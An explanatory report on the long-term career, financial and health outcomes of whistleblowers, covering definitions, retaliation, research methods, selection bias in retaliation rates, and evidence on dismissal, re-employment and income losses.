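# Long-term career, financial and health outcomes of whistleblowers

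## What whistleblowing and retaliation mean

A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. The term dates from the early 1970s, and many countries have since passed laws that forbid employers to punish people for reporting. Britain passed its Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in all member states. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces a group of whistleblower laws.

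Some whistleblowers lose their jobs, savings, health or professional standing, while others keep their jobs or recover later. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to work out how common each outcome is, how long the damage lasts and how much of it the reporting caused. The literature is small. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the aftermath of reporting, covers 34 studies. That count is probably low because the review included only papers from journals on an Australian ranking of business publications, which excluded 656 of the initial 1,077 papers.

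### Who counts as a whistleblower

Most researchers take their definition from a 1985 article by the American management scholars Near and Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by former or current members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers", to people or bodies that may be able to act. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they have to tell someone who might. The definition includes anonymous reporters, as well as internal auditors and others whose job requires them to report. "Illegitimate", the loosest word in the definition, refers to conduct that an organisation's members, or society, do not accept as within the organisation's authority. Near and Miceli's example was the old practice at some firms of making employees buy the company's products.

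An engineer who tells a manager that someone has falsified the test results for a part is whistleblowing. This is internal reporting, meaning a report to someone inside the organisation. Some scholars reserved the word "whistleblowing" for people who went outside, and others excluded reports that went no further than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included reports to any recipient. They argued that telling anyone shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and wants it stopped, and nobody had yet tested whether reports up the chain of command turn out differently. Complaining only that the design is clumsy or the schedule too tight is a suggestion for improvement and falls outside the definition.

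An employee who writes to a regulator about the same test results is a whistleblower by any definition. This is external reporting, which also includes going to a court, a legislator or a journalist. EU law uses the term only for reports to the competent authorities and calls going to the press "public disclosure". OSHA generally protects a report, even a mistaken one, if the employee had a reasonable, good faith belief that a violation had occurred or could occur.

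A former employee who attacks the company in public without revealing any wrongdoing is not a whistleblower. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) calls this public protesting. Former employees who do disclose wrongdoing can count as whistleblowers, since Near and Miceli include former members and the European Union's Directive covers people who learned of a breach in a job that has since ended. A single resignation letter can both criticize and disclose, for example by calling the management reckless and revealing that it hid an accident from the safety inspector. Critics may also meet the same treatment as whistleblowers, including lawsuits and shunning. Their cases therefore have some bearing on how retaliation works, though they cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer it.

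The law usually defines whistleblowing more narrowly than researchers do, so someone researchers count as a whistleblower may have no legal claim. According to Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a research report for the British government, a worker there must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, or the concealment of any of these. British legislation does not define "whistleblower", and volunteers and trustees are unlikely to qualify for protection because they are not "workers".

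### Retaliation, and losses that nobody inflicts

Retaliation is harmful treatment of a person for reporting wrongdoing. Under the European Union's Directive, it can be an act or an omission, so an employer who stops inviting a whistleblower to meetings may be retaliating. In American practice, an action is "adverse" if it would discourage a reasonable employee from raising a concern.

The hard part of identifying retaliation is establishing that the employer acted because of the report. OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide for employees, gives the example of a worker who told her employer that she had called OSHA about a fire hazard. A few days later, the employer refused to let her swap shifts, although everyone at that workplace could do so and the other employees continued to. The timing and the fact that only she was refused suggest a link, but OSHA concludes only that the employer broke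 the law if the call was the reason. Every figure on retaliation depends on someone judging the employer's reason, and in surveys the whistleblower usually makes that judgement.

Formal retaliation leaves an official record and includes dismissal, demotion, suspension, disciplinary charges and lawsuits against the whistleblower. Informal retaliation happens without such a record, as when colleagues stop speaking to the whistleblower (ostracism), a manager gives the interesting projects to someone else, or a former boss privately warns a friend at another firm about them. Lawmakers have tried to cover both kinds. Article 19 of the Directive forbids withholding training as well as dismissal and demotion, and OSHA lists isolating and mocking an employee among the more subtle adverse actions. Informal retaliation is hard to prove because it may consist of omissions, such as leaving the whistleblower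 off invitations.

Official records can also mislead. American law recognises "constructive discharge", in which an employee quits because the employer made working conditions intolerable in response to the report. The personnel file may show only a resignation. Blacklisting, in which other employers refuse to hire someone because of an earlier report, can happen through a written list or by word of mouth.

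Some losses result from reporting itself, even when nobody retaliates. For example, an engineer may spend evenings assembling documents for the regulator. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, describes people teaching themselves legal terminology, looking for journalists or politicians who might help, and preparing evidence for them. In *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing*, Kenny and Fotaki treat whistleblowing as a form of labour that takes a great deal of time and brings new expenses, often while income is falling. Even full compliance with a ban on retaliation would not prevent these losses, but compensation or free legal help might offset some of them.

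Some losses would also have happened if the whistleblower had said nothing. For example, a firm that falsifies its tests may already be failing, and staff who kept quiet could lose their jobs along with the whistleblower.

### From the first report to later work

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a series of four decisions. An observer decides whether something is wrong, then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, then whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can start again if that person reports to someone else or complains about the punishment.

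The engineer will most likely raise the concern with a line manager first. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) studied the steps taken by 868 people who had raised a concern and called Public Concern at Work, a British advice line. Just over half had started with their line manager. Losses at this stage tend to be small, such as criticism, a poor performance review or a change of duties. If nothing happens, the engineer tries higher management, and perhaps a compliance office or a hotline. These channels often promise confidentiality, but Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out that the line manager usually already knows who raised the concern.

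Most people who report outside their organisation do so after two or three attempts to report inside it. Susan Ray, one of De Maria's cases, reported a nurse colleague's treatment of psychiatric patients internally at a Canadian hospital, without success, and then went to the professional regulator, the College of Nursing Ontario. Her colleagues then turned against her. Many people stop sooner. Of the 868 advice-line callers, 484 had raised their concern at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times, though some may have raised it again without calling back.

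Formal retaliation may build up over these stages. In 1974, Rory O'Day described a pattern of intimidation against employees who suggest reforms, in which managers first deny the problem, then isolate the employee, then attack the employee's reputation, and finally force the employee out. Some employers skip the earlier steps, and many of the people Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied met formal retaliation or dismissal after their first report.

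The large financial losses begin when a whistleblower is dismissed or resigns, because pay stops and pension contributions usually stop with it. Kenny and colleagues also interviewed people who had stayed with their employer and whose careers had stalled. Their financial losses build up more slowly and are harder to estimate.

The whistleblower may then dispute the treatment, sometimes under a short deadline. Under the main American workplace safety law, an employee has 30 days from the adverse action to complain, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*. OSHA then investigates, and if it finds merit, the government can sue the employer. In Britain, the whistleblower brings a claim to an employment tribunal. Legal fees, lost time and strain are mostly side effects of the dispute rather than harm that someone inflicts, although the difference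 can be less clear when a wealthy employer drags out a case.

The next stage covers whistleblowers' later work, or lack of it. Some return to their field, some retrain at their own expense, and some retire early. The University of Galway profiles Richard Bowen, who twice reported fraud in the finance sector. He began teaching a night class during the second episode and is now a professor of accounting. Blacklisting and lost promotions harm whistleblowers at this stage, and illness that began during the dispute may continue.

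In this report, "long-term" means a year or more after the whistleblower reported the wrongdoing. Researchers don't agree on a definition. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that some researchers counted one to three years as long-term, while Smaili and Arroyo, in their work on Canadian fraud cases, called everything within three years short-term. A one-year threshold includes most of the useful evidence and still separates a few bad months at work from a lasting change in income or health.

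### Four ways of studying what happens

A workforce survey puts the same questions to a sample of an organisation's staff, whether or not they have reported anything. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires completed by nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. This is the best design for measuring how often retaliation happens, because the sample includes people who reported something and suffered no retaliation, as well as people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. However, a survey of current staff misses people who have left or been dismissed, and it provides little information about anyone's life five years later.

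Researchers who survey known whistleblowers can ask in detail about income, legal bills and health over many years, but they cannot show how common an outcome is among whistleblowers in general. Kenny and colleagues surveyed 92 whistleblowers, whom they found through advocacy groups, existing contacts and then personal referrals. They deliberately recruited only people who were no longer in their old role because of their disclosure, so their survey cannot show what share of whistleblowers lose their posts. Every sample of this kind risks selection bias, which arises when the people in a study differ from the group its conclusion is about.

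To find out whether reporting caused a loss, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A records study with matched comparison tries to estimate this from payroll, court or similar files. For each whistleblower, researchers find someone who did not report but is otherwise similar, say in age, occupation and earlier pay, and follow both. Suppose the whistleblowers earn 20 per cent less after three years, and their matches earn 12 per cent less because the whole firm has shrunk. The estimated loss from reporting is then eight percentage points. Without the comparison, researchers would have attributed all 20 to reporting. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the pairs are matched. It will be wrong if, for example, the whistleblowers were already quarrelling with their managers and the files don't mention it. Informal retaliation appears in the files only through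 its effect on pay or employment.

Records not made for research also have gaps. Vandekerckhove and Phillips used notes that advisers had made to help callers. The notes did not give age or sex, and if a caller never rang back, the researchers could not tell how the case ended. The study had no matched comparison group, so its data can show the order of events but cannot isolate the effect of reporting.

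A prospective study would give even stronger evidence of cause, because it measures people before an outcome occurs and follows them over time. It could show whether a depressed whistleblower had been depressed before reporting. Studies rarely follow whistleblowers over time. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 30 measured people only once.

Interview studies give the fullest account of how one event led to another, including informal retaliation that is not recorded in any file. Kenny and colleagues interviewed 58 whistleblowers and 17 experts alongside their survey. However, interviews depend on memory and on one side's view of the employer's motives, and they cannot be used to calculate rates. Grant Thornton interviewed 14 whistleblowers, 8 employer representatives and 13 people from regulators and similar bodies. It published no percentages from the interviews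 because the researchers had chosen participants for the range of their experience and had not sought a statistically representative sample.

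## How often reporters suffer, and why the figures differ

Published estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer for reporting range from about one in five to more than four in five. The studies differed in whom they surveyed and what they counted as suffering. Some researchers surveyed a whole workforce, while others surveyed people who had called a helpline. Some counted only bad treatment by managers and colleagues, while others counted any stress.

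### Surveys of whole workforces

The lowest figure comes from Australia. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) presented the first results of "Whistling While They Work", a project that in 2006 sent questionnaires to about 23,000 randomly selected public servants in 118 government agencies. A third of them, 7,663 people, replied. In the previous two years, about 12 per cent had reported what the project called public interest wrongdoing, such as corruption or waste, when their job did not require it. The researchers asked them how managers and co-workers had treated them because they reported, on a five-point scale from "extremely well" to "extremely badly", with "the same" in the middle. Of the 877 who answered, 22 per cent said that managers, co-workers or both had treated them badly. Another 46 per cent had noticed no change from either group.

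In a press release from Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission (2007), Brown called the figure still too high, though much lower than expected. Brown also said people could report serious wrongdoing without suffering if they did it internally and carefully, had realistic expectations and organised their own support. The share of reporters who said management had treated them badly varied between agencies, from close to zero to 46 per cent among the 55 agencies with at least ten reporters.

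The project's second round produced a much higher figure. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) covered 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, this time including businesses and not-for-profit bodies. Of the 5,055 who had reported wrongdoing, 42 per cent said that management or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and governance staff, such as auditors and human resources officers, thought the reporter had fared badly in 34 per cent of the cases they had handled or knew of. Their answers are a useful check because most surveys collect only the reporter's account, although the two groups were not necessarily describing the same cases.

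The two surveys counted different people, so the rise from 22 to 42 per cent does not show that Australian employers became harsher. The first survey's figure left out people whose complaint was purely a workplace grievance, such as bullying or an unfair promotion. In the second, these people made up 34 per cent of reporters, and another 47 per cent had raised both a grievance and a public interest matter. The mixed cases tended to go worst, and managers and governance staff saw mistreatment in 54 per cent of them. About a quarter of the second survey's reporters were also describing an employer they had since left.

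Other changes probably pushed the rate down. The second survey included people who report as part of their job, and they met less hostility from colleagues. Brown also judged the sample to be probably unrepresentative, because most participating organisations already had a strong interest in handling reports well.

The second survey is also the source of a widely quoted figure. In Brown's report, 81.6 per cent of whistleblowers experienced at least one *informal* repercussion, such as stress, poorer work performance or isolation. Third Sector, a news site for charities, gave this as the share who face negative repercussions in the workplace. The share with at least one formal repercussion was 48.8 per cent, and 82.4 per cent had a repercussion of some kind. The full list had ten items, ranging from stress to dismissal and legal action. The stress item included stress from the suspected wrongdoing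 itself as well as from the reporting process, so the 81.6 per cent could include people who were treated well after they reported.

Counting stress as harm would also raise the Australian figure from the first survey, from about one in five to about three in five. The survey had no question about stress, so the researchers applied rates from a smaller survey of whistleblowers to the main sample. On that basis, Brown estimated that about 62 per cent of whistleblowers had suffered increased stress and 43 per cent extreme stress.

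International surveys give figures in between. *The Global Business Ethics Survey*, by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US organisation for corporate ethics and compliance staff, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46 per cent of those who had reported misconduct believed they had suffered retaliation after some or all of their reports.

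This figure covers a much broader group than the Australian whistleblowers. The survey listed 26 kinds of misconduct, and in the median country 65 per cent of employees had seen at least one in the past year. Of those who had, 72 per cent reported it. The two medians suggest that nearly half of all employees reported something within a year, compared with 12 per cent over two years in the first Australian survey. Many of the reports probably concerned fairly routine breaches of company rules.

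The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's earlier *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put retaliation in the United States at 44 per cent, up from 22 per cent in 2013. The organisation has since changed its questions on retaliation and says it has no comparable global figures from before 2020. The two American figures are therefore not directly comparable with the later figure of 46 per cent, which comes from a different questionnaire and covers 42 countries.

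### Studies that start from known whistleblowers

The American sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found far worse outcomes. Rothschild said in an interview that they found their subjects through a support service for would-be whistleblowers (Joshi, 2005, *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*). *Parade* magazine had printed the service's free telephone number in the early 1990s. Nearly 1,000 people called, and the man who ran the service shared their numbers with Rothschild.

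The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Dismissal, forced resignation or forced retirement ended the jobs of 69 per cent of the whistleblowers who reported internally and 84 per cent of those who reported externally. Two thirds of the whistleblowers described a severe financial decline. Rothschild told Joshi that everyone the researchers approached had agreed to talk, so refusals did not distort the results. However, people who ring a support line are more likely to need support than people whose reports went smoothly.

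Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 216 cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed them. Employees had exposed 27 of the frauds. In ten of these cases, the employee remained anonymous. In 14 of the other 17, the employee was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had significantly different duties afterwards, a combined rate of 82 per cent.

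The 14 cases are a mixed group. They include Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, who left soon after forcing it to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. Another is Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, who faced legal liability himself and received a 27-month sentence. William Kerley of JDN Realty is one of the three counted as keeping their position, although he claimed losses of $19 million, including the cost of losing his job. One executive, Donald McLendon, appears in more than one case, so the 17 cases do not represent 17 separate people.

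Nobody knows what happened to the ten anonymous employees, so the rate for the full 27 cases could be anywhere from 52 per cent, if all of them escaped harm, to 89 per cent, if none did. Dyck and colleagues suggested that their evidence may understate the harm of speaking up, because people who expected the worst presumably kept quiet.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, use ranges to show this kind of uncertainty. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 cases and could not tell whether it had occurred in three others. They therefore report retaliation in 57–67 per cent of cases, with the lower figure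 excluding the three unclear cases from the retaliation count and the higher figure including them.

Whistleblowing harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43–57 per cent of the cases and improved them in 17–30 per cent. Four people (13 per cent) are known to have received death threats, and the upper estimate is 23 per cent.

These ranges account for missing information but not for chance variation, which is large with only 30 cases. For a rate of about 60 per cent, the usual margin of error would be 17 or 18 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their lists favour famous people and include only whistleblowers who got their information out. Two of the 30, Erin Brockovich and Harry Markopolos, never belonged to the organisations they exposed, so they had no job there to lose and would not count as whistleblowers under Near and Miceli's definition.

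Beri and Baker's cases come from fields other than AI, most often intelligence and energy, but some web pages wrongly present these percentages as findings about AI whistleblowers. The "AI Whistleblower Office" in the title is a body that Beri and Baker want governments to create.

Several other studies began with known whistleblowers, including the survey by Kenny and colleagues, a Dutch study of mental health, and a study of people who brought False Claims Act suits, in which a private person sues over fraud against the US government and receives a share of any money recovered.

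### How selection bias raises the figures

The main results fall into two groups according to how the researchers found people.

| Source | Whose experience it covers | What counted as harm | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, first survey | 877 public servants from a random staff sample | Bad treatment by managers or co-workers | 22% |
| Brown, second survey | 5,055 reporters among the staff of 46 organisations | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 42% |
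| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Reporters in an online panel of employees | Perceived retaliation | 46% (median country) |
| Beri and Baker | 30 people on lists of notable whistleblowers | Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Rothschild and Miethe, in Joshi | 394 whistleblowers, found through a support line | Loss of job | 69% internal, 84% external |
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees in 17 large fraud cases | Loss of job or significantly changed duties | 82% |

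Job loss among Rothschild and Miethe's callers was about three times as common as bad treatment of any kind among the Australian public servants. Differing definitions cannot explain this gap, because losing a job is a narrower harm than bad treatment and should be rarer in comparable samples. Country and period may account for part of the difference, but selection bias probably accounts for much of it.

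An invented example shows how much self-selection can inflate the figures. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 66 of them (6.6 per cent) suffer severe harm. If 40 per cent of those 66 join a support group, along with 1 per cent of the other 934, who have little reason to join, the group will have about 26 members who suffered severe harm and 9 who did not. A researcher who surveys all 35 will find that about three quarters suffered severe harm, even if everyone answers truthfully.

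The distortion depends on how much more likely harmed reporters are to join the group than unharmed ones. In the example they are 40 times as likely, so the odds of harm are 40 times as high in the group (about 2.8 to 1) as among all reporters (66 to 934, or about 0.07 to 1). A larger group recruited in the same way would give the same answer with more apparent precision. Researchers would need both joining rates to work out the true rate of harm, and these are rarely available. If 5 per cent of unharmed reporters had joined instead of 1 per cent, the share of group members who were harmed would fall from about three quarters to 36 per cent, even though the rate of harm among all 1,000 reporters was the same.

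The first Australian project came close to testing this in real life. In 15 of the agencies, the researchers gave a second, longer questionnaire to volunteers who had reported wrongdoing between mid-2002 and mid-2004. About 140 of them had reported public interest wrongdoing, and 66 per cent of these said they had suffered deliberate bad treatment or harm. In the random staff survey, the rate for the same 15 agencies was about 22 per cent, almost exactly the national result. Brown could therefore compare two rates from the same employers, and the volunteers' rate was three times as high. The volunteers' cases were also older, which had left more time for harm to occur, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap.

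In an earlier Australian survey, in 1994 and 1995, De Maria studied 83 Queensland whistleblowers he had found through a newspaper advertisement and word of mouth. All of them had suffered. He concluded that suffering should be part of the definition of a whistleblower, which would make the rate of harm 100 per cent in any study. Brown objected that De Maria's recruitment method was likely to attract aggrieved people, and that a law using such a definition could not protect anyone until they had suffered.

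Still, some of the difference between the two groups of studies is probably real. In the first Australian survey, Brown found that management was more likely to mistreat reporters when the wrongdoers outranked them, when the wrongdoing was more serious and when the case went outside the organisation. The last link could be reversed, since some people go outside because management has already mistreated them. In the second survey, management again treated reporters worse the more senior the wrongdoers were.

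Large corporate frauds often have all three features, so the 82 per cent found by Dyck and colleagues may be a fair guide to how often named employees suffer after publicly exposing fraud by their company's leadership. It is a poor guide to the risk for a clerk who tells a supervisor that a colleague is padding expense claims, and most reports are more like the clerk's. In the first Australian survey, 90 per cent of public interest whistleblowing stayed within the agency.

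### The people workforce surveys miss

Workforce surveys have the opposite bias because they miss people who have left, probably including many of the worst cases. Brown tried to estimate how much counting those people could change the first Australian survey's figure of 22 per cent.

In Queensland, 6.4 per cent of public servants left the public service during the two years the survey covered. Brown assumed, pessimistically, that whistleblowers were twice as common among those who left as among those who stayed, and that all of them had been mistreated.

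Of every 1,000 staff surveyed, about 120 were public interest whistleblowers, and 26 of them reported bad treatment. Including staff who had left would add 64 people, about 15 of them whistleblowers. If all 15 were mistreated, the total would be about 41 out of 135, or roughly 30 per cent. Brown considered even this estimate too pessimistic.

The assumed number of whistleblowers among the leavers is a guess. But even if all 64 had been mistreated whistleblowers, which is extremely unlikely, the rate would still be just under half. Missing leavers alone therefore cannot explain the gap between the Australian survey and rates of 70 or 80 per cent.

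The calculation counts people who left the public service, so it may miss those who moved to another agency to escape their managers. It also relies on the original 22 per cent, although two thirds of the people who received the questionnaire never returned it. Mistreated staff might have been more eager than others to reply, or more afraid of replying.

Later surveys reduce the problem only slightly. A quarter of the reporters in Brown's second survey described a previous employer, so it included some people who had left and found work at one of the 46 organisations, but it still missed anyone who was out of work. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative accepted only people working at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, so it also excluded whistleblowers who had not found another job.

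Timing also makes the figures differ. The first Australian survey covered the previous two years, and the global survey covered misconduct seen in the past 12 months. According to earlier research by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, retaliation begins within three weeks of a report and generally continues for the next 12 months or longer. Many respondents therefore answered before the full effects could show. An employee who reported a fraud in the spring might truthfully say in a survey that summer that nothing bad had happened, then lose a promotion the following year.

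## Job loss, later work and earnings

Few researchers have followed whistleblowers' work and pay for long enough to see lasting effects. The two most informative studies seem to disagree. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, estimated that whistleblowing cost Americans who had brought False Claims Act suits about 7 to 9 per cent of their income, and that the loss persisted ten years later. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, two thirds of the whistleblowers who gave figures were earning less than before they spoke up. Those who had been out of work had gone an average of three and a half years without a job.

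Rates of dismissal were similar in the two studies, and much of the remaining difference between them comes from how the researchers found participants and measured income.

### Dismissal

Dey and colleagues started with a list of 5,138 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers had filed between 1994 and 2012. They obtained court documents for 1,926 of these suits. Current or former employees had brought 1,335 of the suits with documents. Most of these employees held ordinary staff jobs, while about 27 per cent were middle managers and 4 per cent were senior executives.

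Dey and colleagues read the complaints in 897 cases where the employee had raised the problem inside the company before suing. According to the employees, the company ignored the concern in 61 per cent of cases and opened an internal investigation in 6 per cent. Dey and colleagues reported firing in 37 per cent of cases, harassment in 16 per cent, threats in 10 per cent, demotion in 6 per cent and no retaliation in about 21 per cent.

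Those percentages understate how many people lost their jobs. An employee could allege several kinds of retaliation, so the 897 employees produced 1,355 entries, and the researchers divided by the number of entries rather than by the number of employees. Their table lists 505 firings, so if no employee was counted twice, 56 per cent said that the company had fired them. Another 99 said they had quit, so as many as 67 per cent had left, compared with the roughly 45 per cent that Dey and colleagues give. The share who alleged no retaliation also rises, to 31 per cent.

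All of this information comes from the plaintiffs' side. An employee is unlikely to invent a dismissal, because the company could easily disprove it, but the reason for the dismissal is often open to dispute. Fewer than 30 per cent of the suits ended in a settlement.

A bigger problem is that dismissal may be the reason some of these people sued. The government investigates False Claims Act suits in secret, usually for about two years, so an employer often doesn't know at first that a suit exists. Most of the retaliation described in the complaints was therefore probably a response to the internal report. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello's 2010 study of a small group of drug-industry cases, which Dey and colleagues cite, found that few of the whistleblowers had set out to sue, and that they did so because of how the company responded to their internal report. An employee whose manager welcomes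 the report and corrects the billing has much less reason to sue.

The data may also miss some of the better outcomes because courts keep some cases secret. Roughly 2,500 other suits from the period were still under seal when the researchers compiled their list. Many were still under investigation, but judges had kept some closed cases sealed at the whistleblower's request, typically because the whistleblower still worked for the company. The 56 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable guide for employees who report internally and later bring a public lawsuit, but it is too high for all people who report internally taken together.

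Kenny and colleagues found a similar figure in a very different group. Of their 92 respondents, 58 (63 per cent) said their employer had dismissed them and 26 said they had resigned. Fifty-seven had been demoted or moved to more menial work, in many cases before they left. Everyone in the survey had lost or left their old role, so the 63 per cent describes only how people came to leave.

Among respondents, each extra year of age was associated with a 5 per cent higher probability of dismissal and a 7.6 per cent higher probability of unemployment afterwards. Kenny and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the likelihood of dismissal.

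### Finding another job

Dey and colleagues searched a professional networking site for whistleblowers who had worked at publicly traded companies and found 89 profiles. The gap between the job at the accused company and the next one averaged 1.1 years overall, 1.4 years for ordinary staff and 0.9 years for middle managers. The researchers also compared each person's job at the accused company with their next job and with the latest job on their profile.

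| Compared with the job at the accused company | Next job | Latest job, about eight years on |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 31% | 43% |
| Equal | 21% | 15% |
| Worse | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 15% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |

These results are much better than stories of ruined careers suggest. Just over half of the 89 people went straight into a job at least as good as the one they had left, and after about eight years the share was 58 per cent. The researchers rated about one in eight as being in a worse job.

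The full group may have done less well, because someone who never worked again, or who left office work for a warehouse job, is less likely to have a career profile. The researchers started with 1,635 employee whistleblowers, although many had worked at private companies and so fell outside the search. The average gap between jobs also leaves out anyone who never found another job. Profiles list job titles but not pay, which can fall even when titles improve.

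"Self-employed" is the hardest category to interpret because it can cover people in very different circumstances. Two people in the University of Galway's *Case Studies*, a collection of whistleblowers' career histories, would have fitted it for a time, and their profiles might have looked much the same. Martin, who had worked on preventing money laundering at the American bank Wachovia, became a consultant on fraud and risk. One of his clients, Thomson Reuters, later hired him as its head of financial crime. Wendy Addison, who had been group treasurer of a South African health club company, fled to Britain, where at one stage she begged on the street. After losing a job there, she started several projects of her own and took cleaning and caring work to get by.

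The career data also have no comparison group. Many people move up or change industry over eight years, whether or not they have reported anything. If 58 per cent of whistleblowers were in an equal or better job but 80 per cent of their former colleagues were, the whistleblowers would have done much worse than their colleagues. The next part of the study tried to address this.

### Comparing whistleblowers with their colleagues

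For each of the 89 whistleblowers with a profile, Dey and colleagues looked for a coworker who had held a similar position at the same company at the same time and seemed to be of a similar age, preferably of the same sex. They found matches for 86. The paper's headline result on income comes from these 86 pairs. The paper also mentions up to 1,168 whistleblowers, which is the number whose public records the researchers could find.

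This form of matched comparison is called difference-in-differences:

*effect = (whistleblower after − whistleblower before) − (colleague after − colleague before)*

Suppose a whistleblower and a colleague both start with an income of $75,000. Ten years later, the whistleblower's income is $76,000 and the colleague's is $83,000. The whistleblower's income has risen slightly, but it is now about 8 per cent lower than the colleague's. Subtracting the colleague's change in income from the whistleblower's removes anything that affects both people equally and any lasting differences between them, such as one having started with better pay.

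On this measure, whistleblowers' income was 7.3 per cent lower in the year after the lawsuit than in the year before it. The difference was 8.1 per cent over five years on each side and 8.6 per cent over ten. The researchers put the loss at $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

The loss seems to consist mostly of missed income growth. Among all 1,168 whistleblowers with public records, average income on the same measure rose only slightly, from about $74,400 in the ten years before the lawsuit to $76,200 in the ten years after. These figures cover a different and larger group than the 86 pairs, so the comparison is inexact, but they suggest that whistleblowers' incomes stayed nearly flat while their colleagues' incomes grew.

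The estimates are less exact than they appear. The usual margin of error puts the one-year loss between about 1 and 14 per cent. The range for the ten-year loss is only about 7 to 10 per cent, because that calculation uses 3,132 yearly observations instead of 331. But those observations come from the same people, whose income on this measure hardly changes from one year to the next unless they move house, so another year of data on the same person adds much less information than data on a new person would. The researchers' margin allows for shocks that hit everyone in a given year but not for this repetition, so the ten-year range should probably be wider.

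Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate that middle managers who blew the whistle had an income loss of 8.8 per cent over five years and 7.8 per cent over ten, close to the 8.2 and 9.5 per cent for ordinary staff. Their short article on the research, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, says that middle and senior managers did not appear to bear substantial costs, and some summaries say that only ordinary staff lost income. The estimates, which come from the full paper, do not support these statements for middle managers.

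The study has too little data to show reliably how senior whistleblowers fare. It estimated that senior managers' income was 13.8 per cent higher over five years, but that estimate uses only 60 yearly observations, the number that ten years of data on three whistleblowers and three colleagues would produce. Their career histories also cast doubt on a gain, since none of the six senior managers with online profiles is known to have moved straight into an equal or better job.

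### What neighbourhood income misses

Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from where they lived, because they did not know what anyone earned. They used address records to find the person's census tract, a small area that the US Census Bureau draws so that its residents are fairly similar, and used the tract's median income in place of the person's own.

Economists and health researchers often estimate people's incomes from census figures for their area when they lack better data. Cherkin, Grothaus and Wagner, whom Dey and colleagues cite, compared census figures with people's own survey answers and called the census figures a "valid, if imprecise" measure. Such comparisons show that people in richer areas tend to have higher incomes, but the measure may miss a fall in one person's income, because people who lose a job don't usually move house straight away. It would record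 no loss for a whistleblower who took a 40 per cent pay cut but stayed in the same home by living on savings or a partner's salary.

The study's own career data suggest that the neighbourhood measure misses much of the lost income. At the average neighbourhood income of about $75,000, a gap of 1.1 years between jobs would cost more than $80,000 in pay, before any severance or unemployment benefit. That alone may exceed the total loss the measure detected over ten years, which was $65,000, or $6,500 a year.

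The starting date creates a similar problem, because the researchers compared income before and after the lawsuit, and many whistleblowers had lost their jobs before they sued. One of the paper's examples is James Hicks, who warned a sales manager at the software company PeopleSoft that it was concealing discounts from the government. The company dismissed him in January 2000, and he filed suit in March 2003. For someone in his position, the "year before" would begin more than two years after the dismissal, so any drop in income that had already happened would be treated as normal.

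Rewards can also make losses harder to detect, because some whistleblowers may use the money to stay in a neighbourhood they could no longer afford on their pay. Rewards arrive about four years after filing on average.

The measure can also exaggerate losses, because a whistleblower who moves to a cheaper city for a job with the same salary will seem to have lost income. At least 16 per cent of the 89 moved to another state for their next job, and the profiles of more than half did not show whether they had moved.

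An average of 8.6 per cent is also a poor guide to any one person's outcome. The average would be the same if every whistleblower ended up in a neighbourhood 8.6 per cent poorer, or if three quarters lost nothing and the rest moved to neighbourhoods about a third poorer. Someone deciding whether to report would face very different risks in these two cases.

Debt records suggest that at least some whistleblowers were in serious financial difficulty. From the year before filing to the year after, their likelihood of facing a judgment (a court order to pay money) or a lien (a creditor's legal claim on property) rose by 7.7 percentage points more than their colleagues' did. This is a large increase, given that only about 6 per cent of the wider group had faced either in the year before filing. Over five and ten years the difference shrank to about 2 percentage points a year. Bankruptcies did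 not increase.

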